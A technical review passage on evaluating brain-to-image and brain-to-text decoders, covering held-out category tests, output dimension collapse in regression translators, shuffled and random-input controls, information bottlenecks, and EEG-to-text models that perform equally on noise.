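The design also depends on the CLIP text features both to define the clusters and to score some of the predictions. Kim and colleagues point out that a photograph of a street with a dog in one corner may belong to a traffic cluster, so it stays in the training set when the dog cluster is removed. This should make the test easier for the translator, which performed poorly anyway. Shirakawa and colleagues also limited their analysis to two text-guided methods and one volunteer from each dataset.

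Kim and colleagues address most of these points with a hold-out based on the MS-COCO annotations. For each of the 12 broad groups, such as animals or vehicles, they removed every photograph containing a member of the group from one volunteer's training data, then tested the decoder only on photographs that contained a member. They did this for four volunteers, using Brain-Diffuser, MindEye2 and Brain-IT, a more recent decoder that trains on all eight NSD volunteers together. Photographs from the missing group stayed in the other volunteers' data, so MindEye2 and Brain-IT could still learn about the group from other brains.

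Two scores used an object detector, a program that finds and names the things in an image, to check the reconstructions. If the original showed a zebra, the stricter score required a zebra in the reconstruction, while the looser one accepted any animal. Both scores included only photographs in which the detector could find the object, so a perfect copy would always score 100%.

| | Brain-Diffuser | MindEye2 | Brain-IT |
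|---|---|---|---|
| Same object present, group in training | 33.0% | 44.3% | 49.5% |
| Same object present, group held out | 7.3% | 9.6% | 31.2% |
| Any object from the group, group in training | 58.4% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| Any object from the group, group held out | 18.9% | 24.2% | 49.0% |
| Pairwise identification (Inception V3), group in training | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise identification (Inception V3), group held out | 81.2% | 88.5% | 94.9% |
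| Pixel correlation, group in training | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.337 |
| Pixel correlation, group held out | 0.221 | 0.217 | 0.321 |

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 both lost about 78% of their score for the same object. This result supports the third premise well because it comes from a different research group, with four volunteers and a hold-out that doesn't use CLIP. Neither MindEye2's excellent retrieval nor having the missing group in other volunteers' data prevented the loss.

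The loss was also specific to the missing group. On photographs without that group, the same decoders' scores for content changed by at most a tenth as much. As a further control, Kim and colleagues trained a version of MindEye2 from scratch on the first volunteer's data. Removing 1,934 photographs without animals did essentially no harm to its results on the animal test photographs, so the smaller training set didn't cause the damage from removing the 1,934 photographs with animals.

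The pixel correlations in the table don't fit a simple classification account. They fell by only 10% for Brain-Diffuser, 15% for MindEye2 and 5% for Brain-IT. A classifier that puts an animal into the wrong category should also lose the animal's layout, unless something else supplies it. In Brain-Diffuser, the VDVAE stage probably does. The classification account therefore describes the CLIP part of the method better than it describes the whole reconstruction.

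The other is Brain-IT, which kept 63% of its score for the same object. That may reflect better generalisation within one brain or better use of the other volunteers' data. Brain-IT also uses about 40,000 voxels, compared with about 15,000 for the other two, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most. The size of the problem still varies a good deal between decoders.

The effect also depends on how much is missing from the training set. When Kim and colleagues removed a single kind of object, such as giraffes, but kept other animals, the losses were smaller. Small datasets can have similar gaps by accident. In random training sets of 225 photographs, about what a volunteer sees in one hour of scanning, an average of 31.5 of the 80 kinds of object appeared in five photographs or fewer.

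### Why the missing category doesn't appear

A decoder might fail to show a held-out animal because the recording contains too little information about it, because the generator can't produce an image of it, or because the translator never learned to connect the recording to the generator. Kim and colleagues provide evidence for the last explanation, although their main aim was to repair the decoders.

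They used an encoder that represents a picture with DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, and predicts each voxel's value. They trained the encoder without any of the target volunteer's responses to the missing group of photographs, then used it to predict those responses. They added the missing photographs, paired with the predicted responses, to the decoder's training set. The test recordings were still real.

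Across the scores for content and objects, the artificial pairs restored 76–87% of Brain-Diffuser's lost performance, 53–66% of MindEye2's and 37–53% of Brain-IT's. The recordings must therefore have contained usable information about the missing objects, and the generators must have been able to draw them. The translators had lacked examples of the brain activity that goes with such objects.

In Kim and colleagues' tests on the first volunteer, correctly matched pairs from the missing group closed 64% of the gap in the score for the same object. The same number of artificial pairs without that group closed only 2%, so the extra pairs did not help merely by enlarging the training set. Pairing pictures from the missing group with activity predicted for other pictures closed 12%. These mismatched pairs should have helped more if the decoder had improved only by learning to draw more animals,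 for example.

This repair shows that a decoder can learn the category without anyone being scanned while looking at it. It isn't zero-shot reconstruction, because the decoder now has training pairs for the category, even though a model generated the recordings. In a separate comparison, an encoder trained without any volunteer's responses to the missing group still produced pairs that closed 41% of the gap for a version of MindEye2.

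### Photographs that the pretrained models may have seen

A photograph absent from a decoder's fMRI training set may still have been in the training data of its other components. Shirakawa and colleagues warn that the pretraining data of CLIP and the diffusion models probably include MS-COCO. If so, these models may represent NSD's test photographs unusually well.

Takagi and Nishimoto looked for copies of their test photographs in Stable Diffusion's training collection and found no effect on their average score, but this doesn't settle what CLIP may have learned from the same pictures. If CLIP produces more distinctive features for photographs it was trained on, retrieval would be easier even though the recordings contained no more information. Nothing in the MindEye2 results shows that this happened. Testing with pictures that researchers have made themselves or kept off the internet, as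 Shirakawa and colleagues recommend, would remove the doubt.

Kim and colleagues note that CLIP and the diffusion models used in the hold-out experiments had already been trained on the held-out categories, yet the decoders failed on them. Any benefit from that pretraining would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they fell. Scores might fall further with objects that were new to every component.

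Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between encoders and decoders to where the pretrained network sits. An encoder takes a picture as input, so DINOv2 can represent an unfamiliar animal before the model has to predict any brain activity. In a decoder, CLIP may represent a giraffe well, but the translator has to predict that representation from brain activity, and it hasn't been trained on which voxel values correspond to giraffes. Shirakawa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to output dimension collapse, in which a translator's predictions are confined to the subspace that its training features span.

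### Responses and later practice

Neither Takagi and Nishimoto nor Ozcelik and VanRullen appear to have published a reply. Another critique, *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa and four co-authors, 2025), reanalyses a 2024 paper by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima. Zhang and colleagues adopt several of the original findings in their review of imagery decoding but don't retest them. The hold-out by Kim and colleagues is more valuable because it tests the same claim with new experiments.

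Many researchers still use splits that allow overlap between training and test sets. *Neurons++* (2026), a method for reconstructing images and video, follows the standard NSD split to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. *AVID* (2026) introduces a dataset for decoding mental images that people form while listening to descriptions. Its split never places responses to the same stimulus in both sets, but the paper states that related descriptions or source images may appear in each. Either split can measure performance on familiar kinds of scene, but a high score on it can't establish that a decoder handles new ones.

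Some newer work includes a harder test. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) evaluates a method on both NSD and Deeprecon, where the test photographs come from categories outside the training set. Researchers who work only with NSD can run a similar test without new scans by removing all photographs of a category from the training data. As a control, they can instead remove the same number of photographs at random.

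## Why regression decoders stay within the span of their training examples

A ridge translator can predict only weighted sums of the feature vectors of its training pictures. If a new picture has features that no such sum can match, part of the prediction will be wrong however good the recording is. Shirakawa and colleagues attribute the failures on held-out categories to this effect, known as output dimension collapse.

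### From the ridge solution to a weighted sum

As before, the rows of X hold the training activity, the rows of Y hold the latent features, and the ridge weights are W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. For a new recording x, the translator predicts

ŷ = Wᵀx = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

We can collect everything to the right of Yᵀ into one vector,

m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

which has one entry for each of the n training pictures. The columns of Yᵀ are the feature vectors y₁ to yₙ of those pictures, so

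ŷ = Yᵀm = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

The new activity appears only in the weights m₁ to mₙ, which set how much of each training vector goes into the sum. The set of all possible sums is the span of the training vectors.

Suppose two training pictures have features (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and two voxels recorded (1,0) for the first and (0,1) for the second. With λ = 1, m is half of x. A new recording of (1.2, 0) gives the prediction (0.6, 0, 0), and even an extreme recording of (−50, 300) gives (−25, 150, 0). The predicted third feature is always zero. If the new picture's true features are (0.6, 0, 0.8), the best possible prediction is (0.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. The target's squared length is 1, so the decoder cannot recover 64% of it.

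Each column of W solves a separate regression problem for one feature, but if every feature uses the same voxels and the same λ, the vector m is the same for all of them. Two features that always rose and fell together in the training pictures must then do so in every prediction. Shirakawa and colleagues note that researchers often expect such a model to predict the features independently.

The proof extends beyond ridge regression. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, by Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, shows that partial least squares, which first compresses the activity into a few components, also produces weighted sums of the training features. So does kernel regression, which compares a new recording with each training recording through a similarity function. The span depends only on the training pictures, so it is the same for every volunteer and every type of scanner, even when the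 volunteer only imagines a picture.

### Training features that form clusters

Shirakawa and colleagues attribute the collapse on NSD to the lack of variety in its pictures, whose CLIP text features form about 40 clusters. To isolate the effect of variety, they simulated a decoder. They drew artificial features from a number of clusters and simulated brain activity by multiplying the features by random weights and adding noise. They then trained a ridge translator to recover the features and tested it on samples from a new cluster. A prediction counted as correct if it correlated better with the new cluster's centre than with any training cluster's centre.

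The training set always contained 500,000 samples, regardless of the number of clusters. With few training clusters, the translator classified fresh samples from those clusters perfectly but had 0% accuracy on the new cluster. As the number of training clusters increased, accuracy on the new cluster rose until it was also perfect. Adding more samples of the same kinds of picture may therefore do little to help a decoder handle new kinds.

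They then measured how many clusters the translator needed before its accuracy on the new cluster passed 50%. The number grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. This is encouraging, because the number would grow exponentially if the training set had to contain something close to every possible picture. For instance, ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, but ten suitable examples are enough to span all the combinations. The simulation doesn't show how many clusters NSD would need, because it draws cluster centres evenly in all directions, while the features of real photographs are strongly correlated.

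Accuracy on the new cluster was usually highest at an intermediate spread within each cluster, where the training samples covered more of the feature space but the clusters hadn't yet merged.

The predictions stay near the training clusters because of shrinkage, as in the one-feature decoder, where the weight on a measurement was the feature's share of the measurement's variance. The span alone can't explain these results, because the simulated clusters have some spread in every direction and half a million samples therefore span the whole feature space.

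The settings of another of their simulations, with two clusters and 512 features, show how strong the shrinkage can be. The variance within a cluster was about 0.02 in each direction, and the noise variance was 10. If each voxel measured one feature directly, the weight would be about 0.002 in most directions. Along the line between two typical cluster centres, the variance would be about 50 and the weight about 0.83. The translator would therefore preserve most of the difference between the two clusters and remove almost all other variation.

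Better recordings can therefore relax the limit that clustering produces. In the same example, reducing the noise variance to 0.02 would raise the weight from 0.002 to about 0.5. When a direction lies outside the span of the training vectors, as in the three-feature example, even a perfect recording doesn't help.

Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that other kinds of decoding have the same weakness. They list a set of brain-wave recordings whose training and test pictures share 40 object categories, a music study with 540 pieces from ten genres, and a surface-texture study with 191 patches from 21 materials. They recommend checking these studies for collapse but haven't done so themselves.

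### Fewer training pictures than features

Even the most varied set of n training pictures gives a decoder feature vectors that span at most n dimensions. Otsuka and colleagues define the data scale as the number of training pictures divided by the number of latent features. When it is below 1, the training vectors can't span the whole feature space, so the decoder can't reach all of it.

Brain-Diffuser's data scale is far below 1, although it trains on NSD, one of the largest datasets of its kind. With 8,859 training photographs, the data scale is about 0.15 for CLIP text features, 0.10 for the VDVAE's latent variables and 0.04 for CLIP image features. On Deeprecon, the iCNN method has about a million features and only 1,200 training photographs, so its data scale is about 0.001.

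Otsuka and colleagues attribute the collapse to how ridge regression chooses weights when there are too few examples to determine them. They argue that a different constraint might suit the brain better.

The data scale exaggerates the problem, however. If a target were equally likely to point in any direction, the span would contain on average only 0.1% of its squared length at a data scale of 0.001. Real features are much more predictable from one another, so a few hundred directions may capture much of the variation between photographs. Researchers have to measure how much a given training set misses.

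### Measuring the loss without brain data

Otsuka and colleagues measure it with the best prediction, the point in the span closest to the target's true features y:

ŷ_best = Yᵀ(YYᵀ)⁺Yy

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. In the three-feature example, YYᵀ is the identity matrix and Yy is (0.6, 0), so the formula gives (0.6, 0, 0), as expected. The formula doesn't use X or x, so researchers can run this check before they scan anyone and change their pictures if the span misses too much of the test set. The calculation is practical even with a million features, because YYᵀ has only one row and one column per training picture.

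The error of any actual prediction then splits into two parts:

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − ŷ_best‖² + ‖ŷ_best − y‖²

The first part is the within-subspace error, which a better recording or choice of λ could reduce. The second is the out-of-subspace error, which is fixed once researchers choose the training pictures. The two parts sum to the total error because the line from the best prediction to the target is perpendicular to the span. If a translator in the example predicts (0.4, 0.1, 0), the within-subspace error is 0.05, the out-of-subspace error is 0.64 and the total is 0.69.

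Otsuka and colleagues applied this to Deeprecon. They replaced the iCNN method's sparse translator with ridge regression and generated images with Deep Image Prior, a network whose structure favours image-like patterns but which has not been trained on any photographs. Because this prior is so weak, missing features should cause visible damage in the images.

They reduced the training set from 1,200 images to 600, 300 and 150 by keeping four, two or one of the eight images in each of its 150 categories. The error of the best prediction grew as the set shrank, and the images generated from the best predictions became noticeably worse. The generator didn't cause this, because images generated from the true features were nearly perfect. Scanner noise can't be the cause either, because this comparison uses no brain data.

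They then predicted features from the first volunteer's recordings, using all 1,200 training images. On average, the out-of-subspace error made up 70% of the total error for the natural test photographs and 40% for the coloured shapes. Pictures that lay farther from the span had larger total errors. The best predictions and the actual ones produced similarly blurred images. The results for the other two volunteers were similar.

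A better translator can have a larger share of its error outside the subspace. In the three-feature example, a translator that ignores the activity and always answers (0, 0, 0) has a total error of 1, of which 64% is out of subspace. The prediction (0.4, 0.1, 0) is better, but its share is 93%, and the best prediction's share is 100%. The 70% figure means that, with this training set, better recordings could remove at most about 30% of a ridge translator's error on natural photographs. It doesn't mean that the translator is bad, or that one free of the constraint would remove the other 70%, because the recordings may not contain the missing information. For the shapes, more than half of the error lay within the span, where ridge regression could in principle have been right.

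Deeprecon's test categories don't occur in its training set, so the loss might have come from unfamiliar categories rather than from having too few images. As a control, Otsuka and colleagues replaced the images in 50 of the 150 training categories with images from the 50 natural test categories. The best-prediction error still grew similarly as they reduced the training set, which supports their claim that a shortage of images is enough to cause collapse. But the decoder had at most eight images from each test category, so the control is weak evidence about NSD, where many test photographs have a close match in the training set.

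Otsuka and colleagues also ran Brain-Diffuser on Deeprecon. The out-of-subspace share was even larger than for the iCNN features, but the images weren't blurred. Both the best predictions and the actual ones produced photorealistic pictures that differed from what the volunteer had seen. So the collapse can show up as blur when the prior is weak, but a diffusion model hides it with plausible detail.

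The diagnostic measures errors in features, but the prediction with the smallest feature error won't always give the most accurate image, because some generators can produce a visually similar image from badly distorted features.

### Choosing voxels separately for each feature

The weighted-sum proof fails if the decoder predicts different features from different voxels, as in sparse regression, because each feature then has its own set of weights on the training pictures. The review *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) recommends sparse regression because it keeps the predictions of different features more independent.

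Suppose the training set contains two pictures with the features (1,1) and (−1,−1), so the two features always agree. Voxel A records the first feature and voxel B the second. A new picture has the features (1,−1), which the voxels record correctly. Ridge regression gives both voxels equal weight for both features, so their values cancel and it predicts (0,0). A sparse translator that uses only voxel A for the first feature and only voxel B for the second predicts (1,−1), which is correct and outside the span of the training examples.

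If the sparse translator matched the voxels to the wrong features, it would predict (−1,1), a worse answer than ridge regression gives. The two training pictures can't show which match is right, because both voxels correlate perfectly with both features. Sparse regression can therefore leave the span, but it needs training data that distinguish the voxels. With hundreds of pictures, correlations between voxels and features can do this, although noise makes them unreliable.

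Whether this works depends on how many voxels are needed to predict each feature. According to earlier theory cited by Otsuka and colleagues, if a feature depends on only s of d voxels, an ideal method can predict it well from a number of images proportional to s log(d/s). For 100 relevant voxels out of 15,000, this expression is about 500, so Deeprecon's 1,200 images might be enough if the recordings were clean.

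To see what happens with noise, Otsuka and colleagues analysed a model in which each feature depends on a fraction a of the voxels. For each feature, the translator keeps the voxels with the highest correlations and fits a ridge regression to them. The correlations of irrelevant voxels scatter around zero, while those of relevant voxels are shifted away from zero by

α = √(γ / (a(1 + σ²)))

standard deviations. Here γ is the data scale and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, in units where the signal's is 1. The shift is larger when there are more pictures, fewer relevant voxels or less noise.

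The table gives values calculated from their formulas for γ = 0.2 and a = 0.08. The errors are averages per feature.

| | Low noise (σ = 0.1) | High noise (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Error when always predicting the average | 1.01 | 26.00 |
| Error of ridge regression on all voxels | 0.81 | 25.99 |
| Error with only the relevant voxels selected | 0.02 | 25.91 |
| Relevant voxels kept by a filter that keeps 10% of irrelevant ones | 47% | 12% |

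At low noise, ridge regression on all voxels misses about four fifths of the signal, as expected when the span covers a fifth of the dimensions. Perfect voxel selection removes almost all of this error. At high noise, selection is hardly better than chance, and even perfect selection barely changes the total error. Most of this error comes from noise that the model adds to the features, which no translator could predict. Of the predictable part, perfect selection recovers about 9% and ridge regression about 1%.

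Deeprecon appears closer to the high-noise case. Otsuka and colleagues compared responses to repeated pictures and estimated that a voxel's noise in a single trial was five to six times as large as the variation due to the pictures. This ratio doesn't correspond exactly to σ, because real features come from the photograph and contain no noise, and averaging repeated trials reduces the noise in the test recordings. They therefore make only a qualitative comparison. Their simulations broadly support the formulas, including when the noise is in the brain activity, but used σ = 0.1.

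On real recordings, sparse regression had only slightly lower errors than ridge regression for VGG19 features at all four training-set sizes, and no advantage for CLIP features. This matters for interpreting the 70% figure, because a sparse translator can leave the span and still recover little of what lies outside it.

The difference between VGG19 and CLIP fits the sparsity assumption. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond to one small part of the view or to a particular kind of pattern, so a similarly local feature may depend on only a few voxels. Local contrast and many of the units in VGG19's intermediate layers are features of this kind. CLIP spreads information about a picture over many numbers, each of which may depend on voxels throughout the visual cortex. But Otsuka and colleagues changed the ordinary translator's ridge penalty when they switched to CLIP and kept the sparse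 translator's settings, so the comparison may understate what sparse regression can do with CLIP.

### When the span does no harm

Staying within the span does not make a decoder less accurate if the span contains the test items. The span includes far more than averages of the training pictures, because the weights can be negative or greater than 1. Shirakawa and colleagues give an example with two features, in which the training clusters vary along both axes. The translator predicts each feature and combines the predictions, so it accurately predicts a new cluster in a part of the plane where it had no training examples.

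Miyawaki and colleagues' early decoder shows the same thing with real recordings. After training on 400 random patterns of ten by ten squares, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible, it reconstructed letters and geometric shapes. "Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse" (Kamitani Lab, TMLR, 2026) presents sparse regression as building on that study, which used separate decoders for different parts of the image. However, 400 random patterns of 100 squares almost certainly span all 100 dimensions. Any translator that predicted the squares directly would have escaped the hard limit, so the study's success doesn't show that sparsity was necessary.

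### Nonlinear translators

Shirakawa and colleagues state that collapse can also occur in neural networks, and that networks may be more susceptible because they adapt more flexibly to their training data. They don't derive this, and the weighted-sum proof doesn't cover networks in general. The proof does cover some nonlinear translators, such as kernel regression, whose predictions can respond nonlinearly to activity but are still weighted sums of the training features. Otsuka and colleagues add that some very wide networks behave like kernel regression during training (the neural-tangent-kernel regime), and they leave other networks to future work.

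The proof also extends to an ordinary network if the last layer is linear, its weights start at zero, and training uses plain gradient descent on the squared error. Each step then changes these weights by a combination of the errors ŷᵢ − yᵢ. The first predictions are zero, so the first change lies in the span of the training features, and so does every later one. In practice, researchers usually start from random weights and often use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the change to each weight separately. Either can take the predictions out of the span, though not necessarily towards the right answer.

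The available experiments don't settle whether neural networks also collapse onto the span of their training examples. In Kim and colleagues' hold-out test, MindEye2, which contains a neural network, lost about as much of its object score as Brain-Diffuser did. Collapse could explain this loss, but the network could also have learned a poor mapping for animals. In tests for *MIRAGE* (2025), a decoder of mental images, a ridge translator consistently outperformed the more complex networks of the MindEye decoders. Mental images produce a weak signal, and simple models tend to cope better with noise, so this result provides little evidence about collapse. A more direct test would be to project a network's predictions onto the span of its training features and check whether the remainder resembles the corresponding part of the target.

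## What decoders produce from shuffled, random or reduced signals

If a reconstruction depends on brain activity, it should get worse when researchers remove information from that activity. They can scramble the recordings, replace them with random numbers, compress them, or blank out the signals from part of the brain. Each method removes different information, and some still let information about the target reach the output another way.

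### Convincing pictures from shuffled voxels

Shirakawa and colleagues scrambled the recordings for the Takagi and Nishimoto method by shuffling each voxel's values separately across the NSD test pictures. Each voxel kept the same set of values, but each recording now mixed responses to many pictures and so held no information about its own picture. They did not retrain the translators, which had been trained on real recordings.

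Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and displayed the one most similar to it, as measured by several image-recognition networks. Shirakawa and colleagues selected images the same way in two versions of a test with shuffled brain activity. In one, only the translator for the compressed image received shuffled activity, while the CLIP text features still came from real recordings. In the other, both translators did. Both versions produced convincing pictures.

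When the text features were real, brain activity could still determine the picture's content, and selection was needed only to get a suitable layout. When both inputs were shuffled, the photograph could influence the result only through the choice among the five images.

That choice can have a large effect. Suppose that an observer would accept 30% of the images generated from shuffled activity as a fair match. The probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the best of five passes 83% of the time. The first 30% comes from the prior, because the generator's typical images sometimes resemble a typical test photograph. The rise from 30% to 83% comes from selection. If only 1% of single images passed, the best of five would pass just 5% of the time, so selection needs a prior that already produces near-matches. (This assumes that the five images are independent and that the similarity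 score picks a passing image whenever there is one.)

Shirakawa and colleagues similarly argue that the method's outputs vary so little that a few attempts will produce something close to the target.

Selection also narrows the measured difference between good and bad signals. Suppose a single image passes 50% of the time with real activity and 30% of the time with shuffled activity. The best of five would then pass 97% and 83% of the time, so the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 14. Picking one image out of five can also add up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about the target. Naming one of 40 equally common kinds of picture takes 5.3 bits, so selection can supply a substantial part of that information, which comes from the researchers' copy of the photograph.

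The published examples from shuffled activity had already been through the selection, and no pass rate was given. They show that shuffled activity can lead to convincing pictures, but not how often it does. Two additions would separate the effect of the prior from that of selection: a single unselected image for each shuffled recording, and a side-by-side comparison of real and shuffled activity under the same best-of-five rule.

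The experiment provides little evidence about Brain-Diffuser, which did not select its images this way. Shirakawa and colleagues also say that a follow-up report used a fairer rule, in which the researchers generated five images and showed three chosen at random.

### BrainBits and the floor under a score

Shuffling removes all the information at once. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead asked how quickly a decoder's scores fall as it receives less information. They were concerned that a new decoder might beat an old one without extracting more from the brain, because it had learned more about the pictures in the dataset, had a better image generator, or exploited a weakness in the scoring method.

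Their method places a bottleneck between the recording and the latent features. A linear map compresses the voxel values to L numbers, and a second map predicts the latent features from those numbers alone. They trained the two maps together so that the L numbers would keep the information most useful for reconstruction. A standard compression such as principal component analysis would instead keep whatever varies most in the recordings, which may be noise. They repeated the training for different values of L and plotted each score against L.

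To measure a floor, they also trained and tested the whole decoder on random numbers from N(0,1) instead of the recordings. A translator trained this way can learn little more than the average of the training features, so its images show what the training set and the generator produce alone. To measure a ceiling, they gave the generator the true latent features, as in a recovery check.

They applied this to Brain-Diffuser, which uses about 14,000 voxels per volunteer. Brain-Diffuser kept most of its performance on all four scores with a bottleneck of 50 numbers. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The CLIP score here is the similarity between the CLIP features of the output and the original.

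| Score | Floor (trained on noise) | Ceiling (true latent features) | Share of full performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The floors change how these scores should be read. A CLIP similarity of 0.48 sounds like half a success, but this decoder reaches it without any brain data. Nor can it reach 1, because even perfect translation gives only 0.88. A fairer scale runs from the floor to the ceiling:

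(score − 0.48) / (0.88 − 0.48)

On this scale, a raw score of 0.68 becomes 0.5. The rescaling can also change the share that survives the bottleneck. If the full decoder scored 0.76 and the 95% in the table is a ratio of raw scores, the version with the bottleneck would score about 0.72 and keep 86% of the full decoder's margin over noise. The noise-trained version would keep 63% of the raw score and, by definition, none of the margin.

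SSIM is the least informative of the four metrics. Its floor is half its ceiling, and all versions of the decoder score within 0.15 of each other, so keeping 100% of the score means little. DreamSim has a much wider range, and the bottleneck worsens it the most.

The curves level off early, with about 20 numbers enough for most of the performance. Mayo and colleagues found a similar pattern for the Takagi and Nishimoto method, with one bottleneck in front of each of its two translators. To see what the numbers contained, they tried to predict properties of the photograph from them. They could predict brightness, contrast and the amount of edge from very small bottlenecks, and these predictions soon stopped improving as the bottlenecks grew. Predicting the class of the largest object, out of 61 possibilities, took more numbers. Larger bottlenecks may therefore help mainly by adding information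 about what the picture shows.

### How much information fits in 50 numbers

Mayo and colleagues conclude that these decoders use relatively little of the recordings and that many details come from the diffusion model's prior. The baseline set by decoders trained on noise is good evidence for a strong prior. The small bottleneck is weaker evidence, because a few numbers can hold a lot of information.

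In the one-feature decoder described earlier, a measurement with as much signal as noise carried half a bit. Fifty independent measurements of that quality carry 25 bits, enough to label about 33 million images uniquely. By this count, 50 numbers could easily distinguish every photograph in NSD.

But the numbers in the trained bottleneck are not independent. Mayo and colleagues estimated the bottleneck's effective dimension as the number of principal components (uncorrelated directions ordered by variance) needed to cover 95% of the variance. A bottleneck of 50 numbers needed about 16. At half a bit each, 16 directions carry 8 bits, enough to label 256 images. Telling NSD's 982 test photographs apart takes about 10 bits, and naming one of 40 clusters takes 5.3. On this estimate, the bottleneck would carry more than enough information to name the cluster but too little to identify every test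 photograph.

The estimate depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio, which BrainBits does not measure. 16 directions would carry about 27 bits with nine times as much signal as noise, but just over one bit if that ratio were reversed. Directions outside the first 95% of the variance can also be informative if they have little noise.

A bottleneck of 50 numbers still draws on all the voxels, because each number is a weighted sum over the whole list. Suppose that 1,000 voxels measure the same feature, each with independent noise of variance 9. A single voxel carries 0.08 bits about the feature, while their average has a noise variance of 0.009 and carries about 3.4 bits. One number can therefore summarise nearly everything useful in a thousand noisy ones. In real recordings, neighbouring voxels share some of their noise, so averaging helps less than this.

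For the same reason, the comparison with the input exaggerates how much of the signal the decoder wastes. The fMRI recordings have an effective dimension of about 2,257, but much of their variance is noise or activity unrelated to the picture, which a good decoder should discard.

A flat curve applies only to the decoder that produced it, and another decoder might extract more from the same recordings. MindEye2 picked the right photograph out of 300 far more often than Brain-Diffuser on the same dataset. Brain-Diffuser's translator also shrinks most directions towards the average, as ridge regression does when the training pictures are clustered, so a bottleneck may remove little that the translator would have used.

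### Squeezing the signal in a language decoder

Mayo and colleagues also tested Tang and colleagues' 2023 decoder, which turns fMRI recordings into text. A language model proposes possible next words, an encoding model predicts the brain activity that each would evoke, and the decoder keeps the proposals whose predicted activity best matches the recording. One proposal always ranks first, even for pure noise, just as one picture in a library is always the best match. The scores are averages over tasks in which volunteers listened to stories, imagined telling them, watched films or followed one of several voices.

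This decoder starts from about 90,000 values covering the whole brain. With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers, it kept 50% of its performance on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a language model's features. It kept 26% on BLEU and 20% on METEOR, which are both based on matching words. These must be percentages of the improvement over the noise baseline, because the BERTScore baseline is about 0.79 and half of any raw score would be lower than that. If the percentages for images were calculated the same way, they need no further correction for the baseline.

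The language decoder seems to need a much larger bottleneck than the image decoders, but Mayo and colleagues warn that the required size may be exaggerated. The language decoder's full performance is close to the baseline, so there is little room to measure a gradual loss. The effective dimension of the 1,000 numbers was only about 5 to 20, depending on the volunteer.

The decoded texts show the prior's role. In one passage, the speaker describes two people who come from up north, are new to a neighbourhood in Florida and went to college. With a bottleneck of a single number, the first volunteer's output was a fluent story about running to the bathroom, throwing up and feeling ashamed. With 100 numbers, it included two people who had lived in different countries and a woman who moved away for college. With the full recording, it included a shared university and a move from the US to another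 state. The subject matter got closer to the original as the decoder received more information, but all three outputs were equally fluent. Mayo and colleagues chose examples on which the original decoder had worked reasonably well, so typical outputs are probably worse.

### Text from random numbers

The clearest failure on random input involves electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups had reported turning EEG into sentences. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a widely copied design by Wang and Ji, in which a network converts EEG features into input for BART, a pretrained language model. They also replaced BART with two other language models, Pegasus and T5.

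The recordings came from ZuCo, a public dataset of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An eye tracker showed which word each person was looking at, and the researchers computed 840 EEG features for each word. They put each sentence in only one of the training, development and test sets.

Jo and colleagues trained each model once on these features and once on noise drawn from a normal distribution, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. If a model trained on EEG scores as well on noise as on EEG, it isn't using its input during testing. A model trained on noise that does as well as one trained on EEG shows that the score can be reached without brain data.

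They also examined an error in how earlier work measured success, which was the use of teacher forcing during testing. A language model writes one word at a time, each based on the words before it. With teacher forcing, the program supplies the true preceding words at every step, whatever the model wrote. This is normal in training, but in a test it reveals most of the answer. Someone who reads "neither is it a monstrous" can often guess the next word without any EEG data.

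The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which roughly measure the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Training input | Test input | BART | Pegasus | T5 | BART, teacher forcing | T5, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 8.6 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 9.1 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 43.5 |
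| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled BART's score, and the brain data made almost no difference with or without it. When the true sentence was a lukewarm film review, the BART model trained and tested on EEG wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". The version trained and tested on noise wrote that a man studied at the University of Virginia. With teacher forcing, both versions produced the same words for this sentence, several of them correct.

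T5 is a possible exception. After training on EEG, it scored 1.2 points higher on EEG than on noise, and 1.1 points higher with a second combination of reading tasks. The versions trained on noise can't have learned anything about EEG, so the same comparison for them roughly shows the random variation. Their two differences were each 0.4 points, in opposite directions. T5 may have picked up a trace of signal, but two small differences without a significance test are weak evidence, and the sentences were unusable either way.

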